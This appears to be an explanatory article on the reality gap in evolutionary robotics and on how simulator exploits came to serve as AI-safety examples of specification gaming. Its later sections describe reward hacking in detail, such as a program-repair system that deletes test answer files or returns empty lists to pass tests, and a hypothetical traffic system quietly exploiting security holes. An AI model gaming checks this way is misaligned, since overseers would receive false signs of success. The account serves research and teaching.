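# The reality gap in evolutionary robotics and specification gaming in AI

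## Evolving robot controllers in simulation before 1995

Evolutionary robotics designs robots by artificial selection. A computer generates many candidate control programs at random, the researcher has each one tested on the task, and the best become the parents of new candidates, so the researcher does not write the program by hand. Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, trace the method's appeal to the difficulty of foreseeing every problem a robot will meet in an unfamiliar place. In an early paper from the University of Sussex, *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) had already noted that the parts of a control program interact, and that the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts.

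Testing thousands of candidate programs on a real robot takes a long time, so most groups ran the trials in a simulator, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, and moved only the winning programs to the real robot. This last step is called transfer, and it succeeds if the robot then reliably does the task. Transfer sometimes failed because the simulator was wrong about something the winning program had come to depend on. The difference between how a program behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the real robot is called the reality gap.

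AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it, later collected cases of this kind. Writers have described the robot cases as both specification gaming and distribution shift, two terms these researchers use. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers without learning the material. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people train a system and those in which they use it, as when someone who has only driven on dry roads first drives on ice.

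### One evolutionary run, step by step

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes varied copies of the better ones. The scoring formula is called the fitness function, and it serves the same purpose as reward in reinforcement learning. In evolutionary robotics, the candidates are usually controllers, which are programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. These programs are most often small neural networks.

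In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, Floreano and Mondada (1994) ran the whole evolutionary process on a real robot, without a simulator. The robot, a Khepera, was a disc 55 mm across that weighed 70 g. It had two wheels and eight infrared sensors that respond to nearby objects, six on one side and two on the other. Its task was to keep moving around a looping corridor without hitting the walls. The corridor was 8 to 12 cm wide, inside a box of about 80 by 50 cm.

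The run began with 80 networks. Each had the eight sensors as inputs and the two motors as outputs, with some extra connections between the outputs that gave it a little memory. A list of numbers, random at first, set the strength of every connection in a network. Each network in turn drove the robot for 80 motor actions of 300 milliseconds each, or 24 seconds, while the computer scored it. Then the wheels moved at random for five seconds so that the next network would not start where the last one had stopped. A generation of 80 such turns took about 39 minutes.

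The score at each moment was

$$\Phi = V\,(1-\sqrt{\Delta v})\,(1-i)$$

where V measures the average speed of the wheels, Δv the difference between the speeds of the left and right wheels, and i the reading of whichever sensor is closest to registering a collision. All three run from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a controller cannot do well by maximising one of them. A robot that stands still in open space has a V of zero. A robot that spins on the spot at full speed has wheels turning in opposite directions, so the middle term falls to nothing, and a robot that races straight at a wall loses its score through i.

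After all 80 trials, the program picked parents at random, with the odds weighted towards high-scoring networks. It copied their lists of numbers, occasionally swapped a stretch of one list for the matching stretch of another (crossover), and changed some numbers by up to 0.5 in either direction (mutation). It then tested the 80 new networks on the robot, and the cycle continued for 100 generations.

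In the first generations, most of the networks made the robot rotate in place, and the best moved it forward at about 2 mm per second. By around the fiftieth generation, the best networks could steer it through complete laps without touching anything. Over the remaining fifty generations, they improved only in speed.

The Khepera's motors could drive it at 80 mm per second, but the best controllers never exceeded 48, even when Floreano and Mondada extended the run to 200 generations. The sensors and motors updated only every 300 milliseconds, so at full speed the robot would have moved 24 mm between readings, which was too far in such a narrow corridor. The robot was round and could drive equally well in either direction, but every run produced controllers that drove with the six-sensor side in front. Networks that drove the other way got stuck in corners and soon disappeared from the population.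 The fitness function included neither the update delay nor the sensor placement, but selection adapted the controllers to both because they affected the score.

When controllers evolve on a real robot, selection favours behaviour that works on that robot, as intended. The best controllers evolved on a Khepera also worked in new surroundings, in full sunlight, and on other Kheperas whose sensors differed slightly. Selection works the same way in a simulator, but some of the things that affect the score there are not true of any real robot. A simulator exploit is a behaviour that scores well only because of an error or simplification in the simulator. Nothing in the algorithm distinguishes it from behaviour that would also work on a real robot.

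### Why use a simulator at all

Researchers used simulation mainly because evolving controllers on real robots took so long. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites Floreano and Mondada's run, in which 100 generations at 39 minutes each took 65 hours to produce a behaviour as simple as not bumping into things. Evolving a controller for a robot at Sussex to tell one shape from another by sight had taken 36 hours. Jakobi worried about behaviours that might need thousands or millions of generations. At 39 minutes each, a thousand generations would take 27 days of continuous running, and a million about 74 years.

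Running trials on physical robots also raised practical problems. A person or machine has to reposition the robot at the start of each trial and record how it did. Batteries run down, and a power cable gets in the way, so Floreano and Mondada hung theirs from above on rotating contacts. Robots also break, and in the early generations of an evolutionary run they mostly drive into walls. Floreano and Mondada thought most robots of the time were too fragile to withstand this, which is partly why they used the Khepera.

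A simulator avoids all these problems and can run faster than real time. In the Sussex obstacle-avoidance experiments of 1995, one run simulated about eleven hours of driving in about 40 minutes on a workstation.

Floreano and Mondada doubted that simulation was as advantageous as it seemed. A real camera delivers an image at once, but a computer of the early 1990s needed an enormous amount of calculation to simulate the same image. A high-quality simulator could occupy specialist programmers for months and cost more than a robot. They also pointed out that nobody could guarantee a smooth transfer from simulation to a real robot. The Sussex researchers shared the concern about simulating vision. They expected simulators to become slower than real time once robots relied on vision, and built a robot suspended from an overhead gantry so that they could evolve visual behaviour in the real world.

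### Brooks's warning and the Sussex proposals

In a paper for the first European conference on artificial life, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks warned of "a real danger (in fact, a near certainty)" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. He argued that the dynamics of real motors and wheels are very hard to model, and that real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they are supposed to measure, and often measure something else entirely. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey quote him at length in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, their 1995 paper on the Sussex transfer experiments.

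Brooks himself wanted to evolve robot programs and expected to do much of the work in simulation, because real trials took so long. Jakobi and colleagues also suspected that he had robots other than the Khepera in mind, which they thought was far easier to simulate accurately than most. His near certainty came from experience with particular hardware, and it was an open question how far it applied to a small, predictable robot on a flat floor.

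Husbands, Harvey and Cliff, at Sussex, responded with a set of rules for building simulators, which they worked out in papers of 1992 and 1993. The first rule was to base the simulated sensor readings, and the simulated wheels' responses to commands, on large amounts of data collected from the actual robot. Harvey and colleagues also wanted researchers to run the evolved controllers on the robot at regular intervals and correct the simulator wherever it seriously disagreed with the robot. They noted that the simulator has to reproduce only the world the robot senses, which is much poorer than ours. A simulator for a robot that has only touch sensors, for example, can leave out the colour of the walls.

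They put the most weight on noise, meaning random variation. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, gives the example of a real light sensor that, held in one place, returns readings that average 66 but range from 61 to 75. The simulator should then return 66 plus or minus a random amount of about five, generated anew for each reading. Without that variation, a simulated robot in a given spot always gets the same reading, and evolution can produce a behaviour that depends on it. Meeden says that learning algorithms may take advantage of such spurious regularities. With the variation, a controller that needs an exact reading will fail in many of its trials and leave few descendants.

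The third rule concerned the controllers. Neural networks tend to degrade gradually when their inputs are slightly wrong, whereas a conventional program's behavior may change a lot. Harvey and colleagues argued that such a network can tolerate small simulator errors as it does other noise, so the simulator does not have to be perfect.

The last proposal went further and recommended giving the simulator more noise than the real robot has. Any simulator will be wrong in ways its builder has not noticed. If the simulated readings scatter widely enough around the predicted value, the true value will probably fall within that range, and a controller that copes with the whole range will cope with the true value. For example, a real sensor might always read slightly lower than the simulator predicts. That error is systematic rather than random, but a controller evolved to tolerate readings on both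 sides of the prediction should tolerate the low ones.

This argument is attractive but hard to reconcile with the advice to measure the real noise and copy it, since careful measurement has little point if extra noise is harmless. If extra noise can do harm, experimenters need to know how much is too much, and the early papers gave no such limit.

They also had little evidence. The experiments that Harvey and colleagues reported in 1992 used only a simulated wheeled robot with bumpers and whiskers, and comparison with the physical robot was just beginning. When they scored each controller by its average over several noisy trials, the winners did well on average but had some terrible runs. When they scored by the worst trial instead, the winners' worst runs were nearly as good as their average. This suggests that noise combined with strict scoring produces sturdier controllers, though the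 experiments showed this only in simulation. Harvey and colleagues called simulation sensible for the short to medium term, but said they had strong doubts about it after that.

### Transfer attempts before 1995

Meanwhile other groups had been moving controllers from simulators to robots, and Jakobi and colleagues reviewed how they had fared.

Mondada and Verschure worked with a Khepera robot and a network that learned as it ran, so their experiment was not strictly evolutionary. The behaviour looked similar in simulation and in reality, but on the real robot it was significantly less robust, and the network needed far more learning steps to reach a reasonable standard. Jakobi and colleagues thought this was partly because the simulator contained no noise.

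Miglino, Nafasi and Taylor evolved networks for a simple Lego robot, using a very crude computer model of it. The real robot behaved quite differently from the simulated one, which the 1995 review counts as a poor result. The later survey by Meyer and colleagues, which draws on a 1995 publication from Miglino's group, is more favorable. The robot had to explore as much as possible of a white surface with a black border, using two sensors that distinguished black from white. According to the survey, the controllers did this well in the real world, even though the robot's paths differed significantly from the simulated ones.

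Both descriptions can be right, because one concerns whether the robot moved as it had in simulation and the other whether it did its job. Jakobi later adopted the second criterion, holding that a controller has crossed the reality gap if it reliably does in reality what it evolved to do, whether or not the movements match. By that standard, a controller can transfer successfully despite a large reality gap, as the Lego robot's seems to have done.

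Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi also used a Khepera, and they had followed the advice to measure by basing their simulator on readings sampled from the robot's real sensors. Their controllers still transferred badly. Jakobi and colleagues put this down to sampling that was too coarse, with perhaps too few readings at each point to capture how much the sensors varied. But when Nolfi's group continued evolution for a few generations on the real robot, they got controllers that were both successful and robust. At Floreano and Mondada's pace, five generations take a little over three hours, compared with 65 for a full run. The quick recovery suggests that the networks evolved in simulation needed only a small correction.

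Meeden later recommended this mixture of simulated and real evolution as perhaps the best compromise between speed and accuracy. But in her experiments with a Khepera robot that had to face a light, performance fell sharply on transfer, and further evolution on the robot did not quite restore it to the simulated level.

Other transfers went well from the start. Yamauchi and Beer used the manufacturer's simulator to evolve networks that let a larger robot, the Nomad 200, tell two landmarks apart by sonar. The real robot behaved very much like the simulated one and was only slightly less successful. Jakobi and colleagues guessed that the simulator was very accurate and that the networks, whose internal activity changed continuously over time, tolerated small discrepancies well. Grefenstette and Schultz, whose work is described in the survey by Meyer and colleagues, evolved sets of rules in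 simulation that steered a Nomad 200 past obstacles to a goal, and the rules also worked on the real robot. Thompson had considerable success with a hybrid in which the electronic circuits and motors were real and only the sonar was simulated. His sonar model was rather crude and his robot was cumbersome, but he had added noise.

Brooks's near certainty of failure was too strong, since several controllers had worked well when moved from simulation to real robots. It is harder to say why some did and others did not. The pattern fits the Sussex proposals fairly well, since the simulator without noise produced fragile behaviour, while a crude one with noise did better than its crudeness would suggest. But the projects also differed in almost everything else, including the robot, the task, the kind of controller and the training method, and none had changed only the noise while keeping the robot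 and task the same. The explanations were also guesses made afterwards by a team that included two of the people who had proposed the rules.

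## Jakobi's experiments on noise and transfer, 1995 to 1997

In 1995, Nick Jakobi, a postgraduate student at Sussex, worked with Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey to compare different levels of simulator noise, which earlier work had not done. They evolved controllers for one robot, the Khepera, on two tasks, changing only the noise level within each task.

### A simulator fitted to one robot

They started from general equations of elementary physics with the constants left blank. Then they recorded what the real robot's sensors and wheels did in known situations, and chose the constants that made the equations fit. For example, the Khepera's infrared sensors send out light and measure how much comes back from nearby objects. The simulator traced ten rays from each sensor, spread over a half circle, and calculated the reading as

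$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \cos\theta_i \left(\frac{a}{d_i^2} + b\right)$$

where dᵢ is the distance along ray i to the nearest object and θᵢ is the angle at which the ray leaves the sensor. A ray pointing straight out counts in full, a ray pointing sideways hardly counts, and the reading rises steeply as an object gets closer. The measurements gave a = 3515.0 and b = −91.4.

The Khepera constantly corrects the speed of its wheels, so the simulator had to do the same. The three settings that made the simulated robot move most like the real one turned out to match those in the robot's own speed regulator, which suggests that this part of the model was close to accurate. The group left out features that seemed unimportant, such as the height of objects, and ignored differences between individual sensors, although real robots have them.

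The first task was to cover as much ground as possible in a square arena, 50 cm on a side, without hitting the walls or the four cardboard cylinders inside. The fitness function was

$$F = V\,(1-\sqrt{D})$$

where V is the sum of the wheel speeds over the trial, so faster robots score more. To get D, the program took the difference between the left and right wheel speeds at each step, added up these differences with their signs, and dropped the sign of the total. Left turns therefore cancel right turns, and a robot loses most if it always turns the same way. Floreano and Mondada's formula also had a term for nearness to obstacles. Jakobi and colleagues dropped it because in such a cluttered arena a robot cannot go fast and straight unless it avoids things.

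The second task was to drive to a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena. Fitness was one divided by the squared distance to the lamp summed over all time steps, which rewarded robots that got close early.

The group used three noise levels. The first was no noise at all. The second, observed noise, gave the simulated sensors and motors random errors with the same spread as the errors measured on the real robot. The third doubled that spread. They ran evolution five times at each level for each task, thirty runs in all. Every run began with 64 random networks and made 1,000 fitness evaluations, each of them the average of two 20-second trials. Finally they loaded the evolved networks onto the real Khepera and marked, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the behaviour in simulation. These were the mean marks:

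| Task | No noise | Observed noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Most of the controllers transferred at least fairly well. Every controller Jakobi and colleagues saw showed at least some similarity between its real and simulated behaviour. All ten controllers evolved with observed noise scored at least 6, and one light seeker scored the full 10. The group concluded that simulation can produce working controllers for simple cases if the builder takes great care and includes the right amount of noise.

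When a controller's behavior on the real robot didn't match the simulation, controllers evolved without noise mostly moved more erratically than they had in simulation. Those evolved with double noise usually moved more smoothly or responded less to their surroundings.

### How two controllers failed

One of the obstacle avoiders depended on the perfect repeatability of a simulator without noise. It always turned exactly ninety degrees there, so it followed the same path around the room again and again and scored well. Its network was blind on one side, but this did no harm as long as the path repeated. The real Khepera never responds exactly the same way twice, so it never settled into the loop and ran into objects on its blind side.

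Small errors are enough to break such a loop. Suppose each real turn misses 90 degrees by about 3 degrees in either direction, and the errors are independent. They partly cancel, so the typical total grows with the square root of the number of turns. After 16 turns, or four laps of a square room, the heading is off by about 3 × √16 = 12 degrees. A robot that crosses the 50 cm arena on that heading ends up about 10 cm off course, which is more than the 8 cm width of the cylinders.

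The other failure came from too much noise. One light seeker was close to ideal in its double-noise simulator, if a little jittery, but useless on the real robot, where it got a 2, the lowest of the thirty marks. Its network used two light sensors, one on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors caught only a little light. The network divided sensor readings into bands, and a reading in the lowest band did not drive the wheel. At real noise levels, the two readings were never above that band at once, so the wheels never drove forward together. The robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and sometimes backed away into the rear wall. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally lifted both readings above the lowest band at once, which moved the robot forward.

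Both behaviours exploited the simulator. The second is a problem for the earlier Sussex proposal to add extra noise, which was based on the assumption that a controller able to cope with a lot of noise would cope with less. This light seeker needed the noise to reach the lamp.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The researchers awarded the marks themselves by eye and could not see what an objective scoring system would look like. Each mean comes from only five runs, so a single controller can change the ranking. Without the jittering robot, the double-noise light seekers average 6.25, better than those evolved without noise. The marks also measured resemblance rather than success, so the robot with the ninety-degree turns got a 5 even though it hit objects.

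Later writers drew different advice from the work on noise. Meeden concluded that if simulated noise cannot match the real amount, too much is better than too little. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) treats the 1995 experiment as evidence that too much can also do harm. The mean results from 1995 don't show which error is worse, since double noise did slightly better than no noise at obstacle avoidance and slightly worse at light seeking. Observed noise did better on average than either of them on both tasks.

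A simulator can misrepresent how noise is shared between sensors, as well as how much noise there is. Meeden placed two real light sensors an inch apart, two feet from a bulb, and found that their readings rose and fell together, with a correlation of 85 percent. Simulators normally gave each sensor independent noise. She evolved Khepera controllers in simulation with partly shared noise, then continued evolution on the robot. These controllers scored 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly but significantly better than the 0.763 for controllers from a simulator with independent noise. The advantage was clear only when the total noise was 5 percent, and at 10 percent the two kinds of noise gave similar results.

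Jakobi and colleagues saw some, though inconclusive, support for the idea that noise can blur a simulator's faults, since their simulator had worked despite its simplified noise and identical sensors. Even with a robot as simple as the Khepera, they had trouble simulating interference between its infrared and light sensing. They expected their approach to quickly become impractical as robots interacted with their surroundings in more complex ways, and for those cases they still recommended evolving controllers on real robots.

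### Jakobi's diagnosis

By 1997 Jakobi thought that this pessimism rested on a mistaken idea of what a simulator is for. Builders had tried to copy everything that might affect the robot, but a simulator always leaves some things out and models the rest slightly inaccurately. He asked instead what properties a controller needs to work on the real robot despite both faults.

Jakobi divides the contents of a simulator in two. The base set is the real interactions between robot and environment that the builder sets out to model, such as how the wheels respond to commands. Implementation aspects are features of the simulator that have no counterpart in reality but that a controller can come to depend on. Builders introduce some of them without noticing. Suppose a builder knows that a sensor pointed in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13. The program has to return a particular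 number, so it might pick one at random or always return 7. The range belongs to the base set, but the choice of numbers within it is an implementation aspect unless it matches the real sensor. Builders add other implementation aspects on purpose, as simple substitutes for situations that are hard to model.

Jakobi argued that a controller will transfer if it depends only on the base set and tolerates the errors in the simulator's model of the base set. He called a controller with the first property base set exclusive and one with the second base set robust. A controller that lacks one of these properties may still transfer by chance.

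To produce such controllers, Jakobi proposed varying the simulator at random from one trial to the next. The implementation aspects should vary so much that no controller can score well consistently by using them. The base set should vary less, by roughly as much as the builder thinks the model could be wrong. He called this the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis. It was radical because he held that any controller that scored reliably well in a simulator built this way would transfer, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulator was.

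The variation has to come between trials because controllers can learn to use noise that is always there. The jittering light seeker could rely on doubled noise because every trial had it. If the noise had been normal in some trials and doubled in others, the light seeker would have done badly in the normal ones. Jakobi kept realistic noise within each trial as part of the base set, but wanted its level to change between trials along with everything else.

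In an invented example, a simulated room has a bright patch on one wall that the real room lacks. One controller steers by the patch and scores 100 when it is present and 0 when it is missing. Another steers by the walls and scores 80 either way. If the patch is in every trial, the first controller scores higher but then fails in the real room. If the patch is in only half the trials, the first controller averages 50, so the second scores higher.

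The number of trials also matters. With two trials per evaluation, as in 1995, the patch would appear in both a quarter of the time, giving the bad controller a perfect 100. With ten trials, that controller would score above 80 only about one time in a hundred. A more sophisticated controller could use the patch when it was present and the walls otherwise, and average 90. Jakobi accepted that it may be impossible to rule out every such trick, but he argued that if the variation is wide enough, controllers that ignore an unreliable feature will evolve much more easily than controllers that make reliable use of it.

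### Two tests with deliberately crude simulators

If accuracy matters so little, a simulator can be very simple. Jakobi called such programs minimal simulations, and he tested two of them.

In the first experiment, a Khepera drove down a corridor towards a T-junction and passed a light on its left or right. At the junction it had to turn to the side where the light had been, so its controller needed some form of memory. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and had no T-maze, only two straight corridors. When the simulated robot reached the end of the first, the program turned it through ninety degrees and put it in the middle of the second, facing the wall. The Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so their readings were almost the same as at a real junction. The main difference was behind the robot, where a real maze has an opening and the simulator had a solid wall. Jakobi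 treated the readings from that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect, making them high in some trials, low in some and random in others. He also varied the width and length of the corridors, the length of the lit section, the robot's starting angle, the response of its infrared sensors, and how far it veered when it should have gone straight.

Good controllers appeared within about 1,000 generations. Those generations covered 45 million seconds of simulated driving, or about 17 months, and took four hours to run on a workstation. Jakobi then ran one of the evolved networks on the real robot 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide, and it did the task satisfactorily every time. The simulated corridors had never been narrower than 13 cm, so a third of these trials used a corridor narrower than any the network had evolved in.

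The second test used the Sussex gantry robot, which had to tell a white triangle from a white square on a black wall and drive to the triangle. Controllers evolved earlier on the real machine had succeeded about 80 percent of the time, but only in the right lighting. They failed if someone opened the blinds, and failed completely under a set of lamps that flashed at different rates.

With few exceptions, a camera pixel aimed at the black wall read between 0 and 13 under the flashing lamps, and a pixel aimed at either shape read 14 or 15. Instead of simulating the lamps, Jakobi used those ranges, together with the way the robot moved, as his base set. The values within each range were an implementation aspect. In some trials they changed over time, in others they changed as the robot turned, and in others they stayed fixed. Pixels aimed at the floor or ceiling could return anything from 0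 to 15, so they were no use to a controller. Jakobi also varied the camera angle, the corners of the shapes and the robot's momentum from trial to trial, to allow for the real robot's slightly warped mirror and loose drive belts.

The network he tested evolved over almost 6,000 generations, which took about 12 hours of computing and simulated more than three years of robot time. Under the disco lights, the real robot reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. One failure happened while Jakobi was polishing the gantry's rails and blocking the light with his body. In three others, the robot missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time.

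These are strong results for such crude simulators, but each comes from a single evolved network. Jakobi also did not run either task without the variation between trials, so the tests show that his method can work but not how much of the success came from the variation. He had also changed both the design of the networks and the way they evolved, which further weakens the comparison with the earlier gantry controllers.

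A later experiment makes the role of variation harder to judge. In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi reported evolving controllers for an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors, using a simulator that was realistic only while the robot walked properly. The simulator was badly wrong when legs clashed or the belly dragged, but a controller that walked well never got into those situations. The controllers worked on the real robot even though Jakobi had added no random variation. He warned that this shortcut may be useless for many robots, because the builder has to know in advance what successful behaviour will look like, and that behaviour has to be easier to model than everything else the robot might do.

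### What the method costs

A controller that has to cope with many versions of the world is harder to find than one that copes with a single version, and Jakobi wrote that with too much variation, reliable controllers fail to evolve. He ran into this problem on the gantry task. He began with the networks and evolutionary method of the earlier real-world experiment so that he could compare the two experiments directly, but repeated runs produced no reliable controller. He concluded that those networks could not be made robust enough and switched to another design.

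Minimal simulations also lose an advantage of evolving controllers on a real robot. Floreano and Mondada's controllers adapted to details that nobody had specified, but in a minimal simulation evolution can use only the details that the builder thought to include.

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), which introduces a rival method, also objects that Jakobi gave no general procedure for choosing what to vary or how. Builders therefore often need many experiments and much fine-tuning, the kind of work they hoped an automatic method would spare them. Jakobi himself had written that the hardest part of making implementation aspects unreliable is identifying them, since most are by-products of the modelling and can be hard to spot. If the builder misses one, it stays the same in every trial, and controllers can still exploit it.

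## How simulator exploits became examples in AI safety, 2018 to 2020

By 2016, AI safety researchers had names for failures like those of Jakobi's robots. That year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed reward hacking and distribution shift among five practical problems with learning systems. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system trained on reward. Some of the paper's examples were imaginary, such as a cleaning robot that makes messes to earn more reward for clearing them up. Researchers who used evolutionary algorithms had plenty of real examples but had published few of them.

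### The Lehman collection

Until 2018, these stories had mostly spread by word of mouth. A researcher who ran into a bug usually fixed it, repeated the experiment and published only the final result. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) was written to get the stories into print. The organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received more than 90, and selected a "greatest hits" collection. The first version had 27 anecdotes, and the version published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020 had 32. Everyone behind a selected story became a co-author, so the accounts are largely first-hand.

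The collection separates two kinds of failure. In one, called "selection gone wild" in the first version and "misspecified fitness functions" in the journal version, the formula rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted. In the other, "unintended debugging", evolution exploited a bug in the software or hardware. The remaining anecdotes are about valid solutions that went beyond expectations and results that resembled biology. Lehman and colleagues connect the misspecified fitness functions to AI safety, as concrete examples of how hard it is to foresee what an incentive will produce. For simulator bugs, they advise looking regularly at what the simulated solutions actually do.

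They also conclude, from the number and variety of the stories, that surprise is common in digital evolution. The collection can't show how common, because the organisers asked for surprises and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of practitioners as a next step. Under the stricter standard in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety testing for language models, anyone who reports a rate of reward hacking should give the number of independent runs, the system's opportunities to cheat, and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit. Jakobi's 1995 experiment came closer to meeting this standard, since he and his colleagues scored all thirty of their controllers, good and bad.

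The published record probably understates how often fitness functions fail. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that these failures often go unreported because researchers can see them as their own mistakes and because the failures happen before the polished experiment.

### How the exploits worked

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that had bodies of connected blocks, with small neural networks that drove their joints. For creatures on land, fitness was average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like movement, but they became tall and stiff and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. When a stiff 10-metre tower topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves 5 metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over the ten seconds. A tower twice as tall scores twice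 as much, so selection favours height. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

A patch like this may only lead to the next exploit. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that did not move. He then scored creatures by the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. These creatures were not jumping, but some scored almost ten times better than the earlier jumpers.

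Sims's swimmers exploited an error in the simulated physics. His program at first calculated motion with Euler's method, which moves time forward in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements and large for fast ones. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring is a simple example. In reality its energy E stays the same, but under Euler's method each step changes it to

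$$E_{\text{next}} = E\,(1 + \omega^2\,\Delta t^2)$$

where Δt is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4 percent in energy every second. At ten bounces a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold in the same time. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but they too gained free energy from fast movement. Some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In Jakobi's terms, the integration error was an implementation aspect, since real water has nothing like it.

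Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they evolved soft robots in simulation. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells, and the steps became so long that the bottom cells sank into the floor before the program detected the contact. The program then pushed the cells back up, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

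In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design the control program for a brake that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program sets the pressure on the drums. It has to stop the plane without putting too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot. Feldt expected to need many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The evolved programs braked so hard that the force was too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero, as an old odometer goes from 99,999 back to 0. The simulator therefore recorded a catastrophic force as zero and gave a perfect score. Nineteen years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* asked readers to imagine an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a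 related kind of programming error, in its reward function.

GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolving changes to their code, and it involves no simulated physics. Its fitness function is the number of tests that the repaired program passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files, and one evolved program deleted the files. With the files gone, the test function gave every program a perfect score.

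### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit on a real chip with internal connections that software can rearrange. The circuit had to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperatures found in the laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Thompson also disabled the parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but performance got worse. The working parts had come to depend on some subtle electromagnetic influence from the disconnected ones.

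Lehman and colleagues classify this circuit as a solution that exceeded expectations. It evolved without a simulator, so there was no reality gap, but it still depended on the conditions in which it evolved. Floreano and Mondada's controllers also evolved on real hardware, yet they had worked on other Kheperas and in full sunlight. Evolving on a real machine guarantees only that the result works on that machine, under the conditions of the trials.

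### Krakovna's list

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published a list of about 30 examples of specification gaming and invited readers to submit more through an online form. She drew on the Lehman collection and on earlier lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. She included only behaviours that satisfied the stated objective through what was clearly a hack, and left out solutions that were merely poor or surprising.

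*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list with entries up to 2021, has 62 examples, each with a short description and a source. Fourteen come from the Lehman collection, including Sims's falling and twitching creatures, Krcah's creatures on poles, Cheney's vibrating robots, Feldt's brake and both GenProg cases. Thompson's circuit is also included, although it did exactly what he wanted as long as the chip and the temperature stayed the same, so the entry criterion was evidently not applied very strictly.

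Krakovna later wrote that the list had been surprisingly influential for about ten hours of work. She attributed this partly to its being fun to read and partly to its standard format and outside contributions. She also found it useful in arguments. People who hear one example tend to reply that the designer could simply close the loophole, but this is harder to say after fifty examples, each with a different loophole. The argument is fair regardless of how often exploits occur, but it assumes that loopholes are hard to foresee. The examples support this assumption, since the designers had usually missed the loopholes.

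### Does the real world have simulator bugs?

Many of the examples depend on errors in a simulator, but Krakovna and colleagues argued in their 2020 article for DeepMind that the same problem can arise in the real world. They were answering the possible objection that a real-world system has no simulator to exploit. Their example was a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They considered the bug incidental and the underlying problem "a failure of abstraction". The designer had made an incorrect assumption about the simulated physics, and designers make incorrect assumptions about the real world as well. Someone who builds a system to optimise traffic might assume, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that the software routing the traffic has no security holes. A sufficiently capable system could find one and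 use it.

They also expected the problem to grow as algorithms improve. A strong algorithm can find an intricate way to exploit a small mistake in the specification, while a weaker one might miss it and produce something closer to what the designer wanted.

The traffic system is hypothetical, but the list has a few cases from real hardware. In one, a circuit meant to evolve into an oscillator became a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. In another, someone attached a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, then rewarded it for speed and penalised it when its bumper sensors registered a hit. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back. This story comes from a single tweet, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the argument well because the owner had assumed that the sensors would detect every collision.

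The analogy is imperfect because a robot that slides along by exploiting a simulator bug will fail visibly as soon as someone runs it on a real floor, whereas if a traffic system exploits a real security hole, the exploit keeps working and the score stays high. The people running the traffic system may therefore have less reason to notice that anything is wrong.

### No citations to Jakobi

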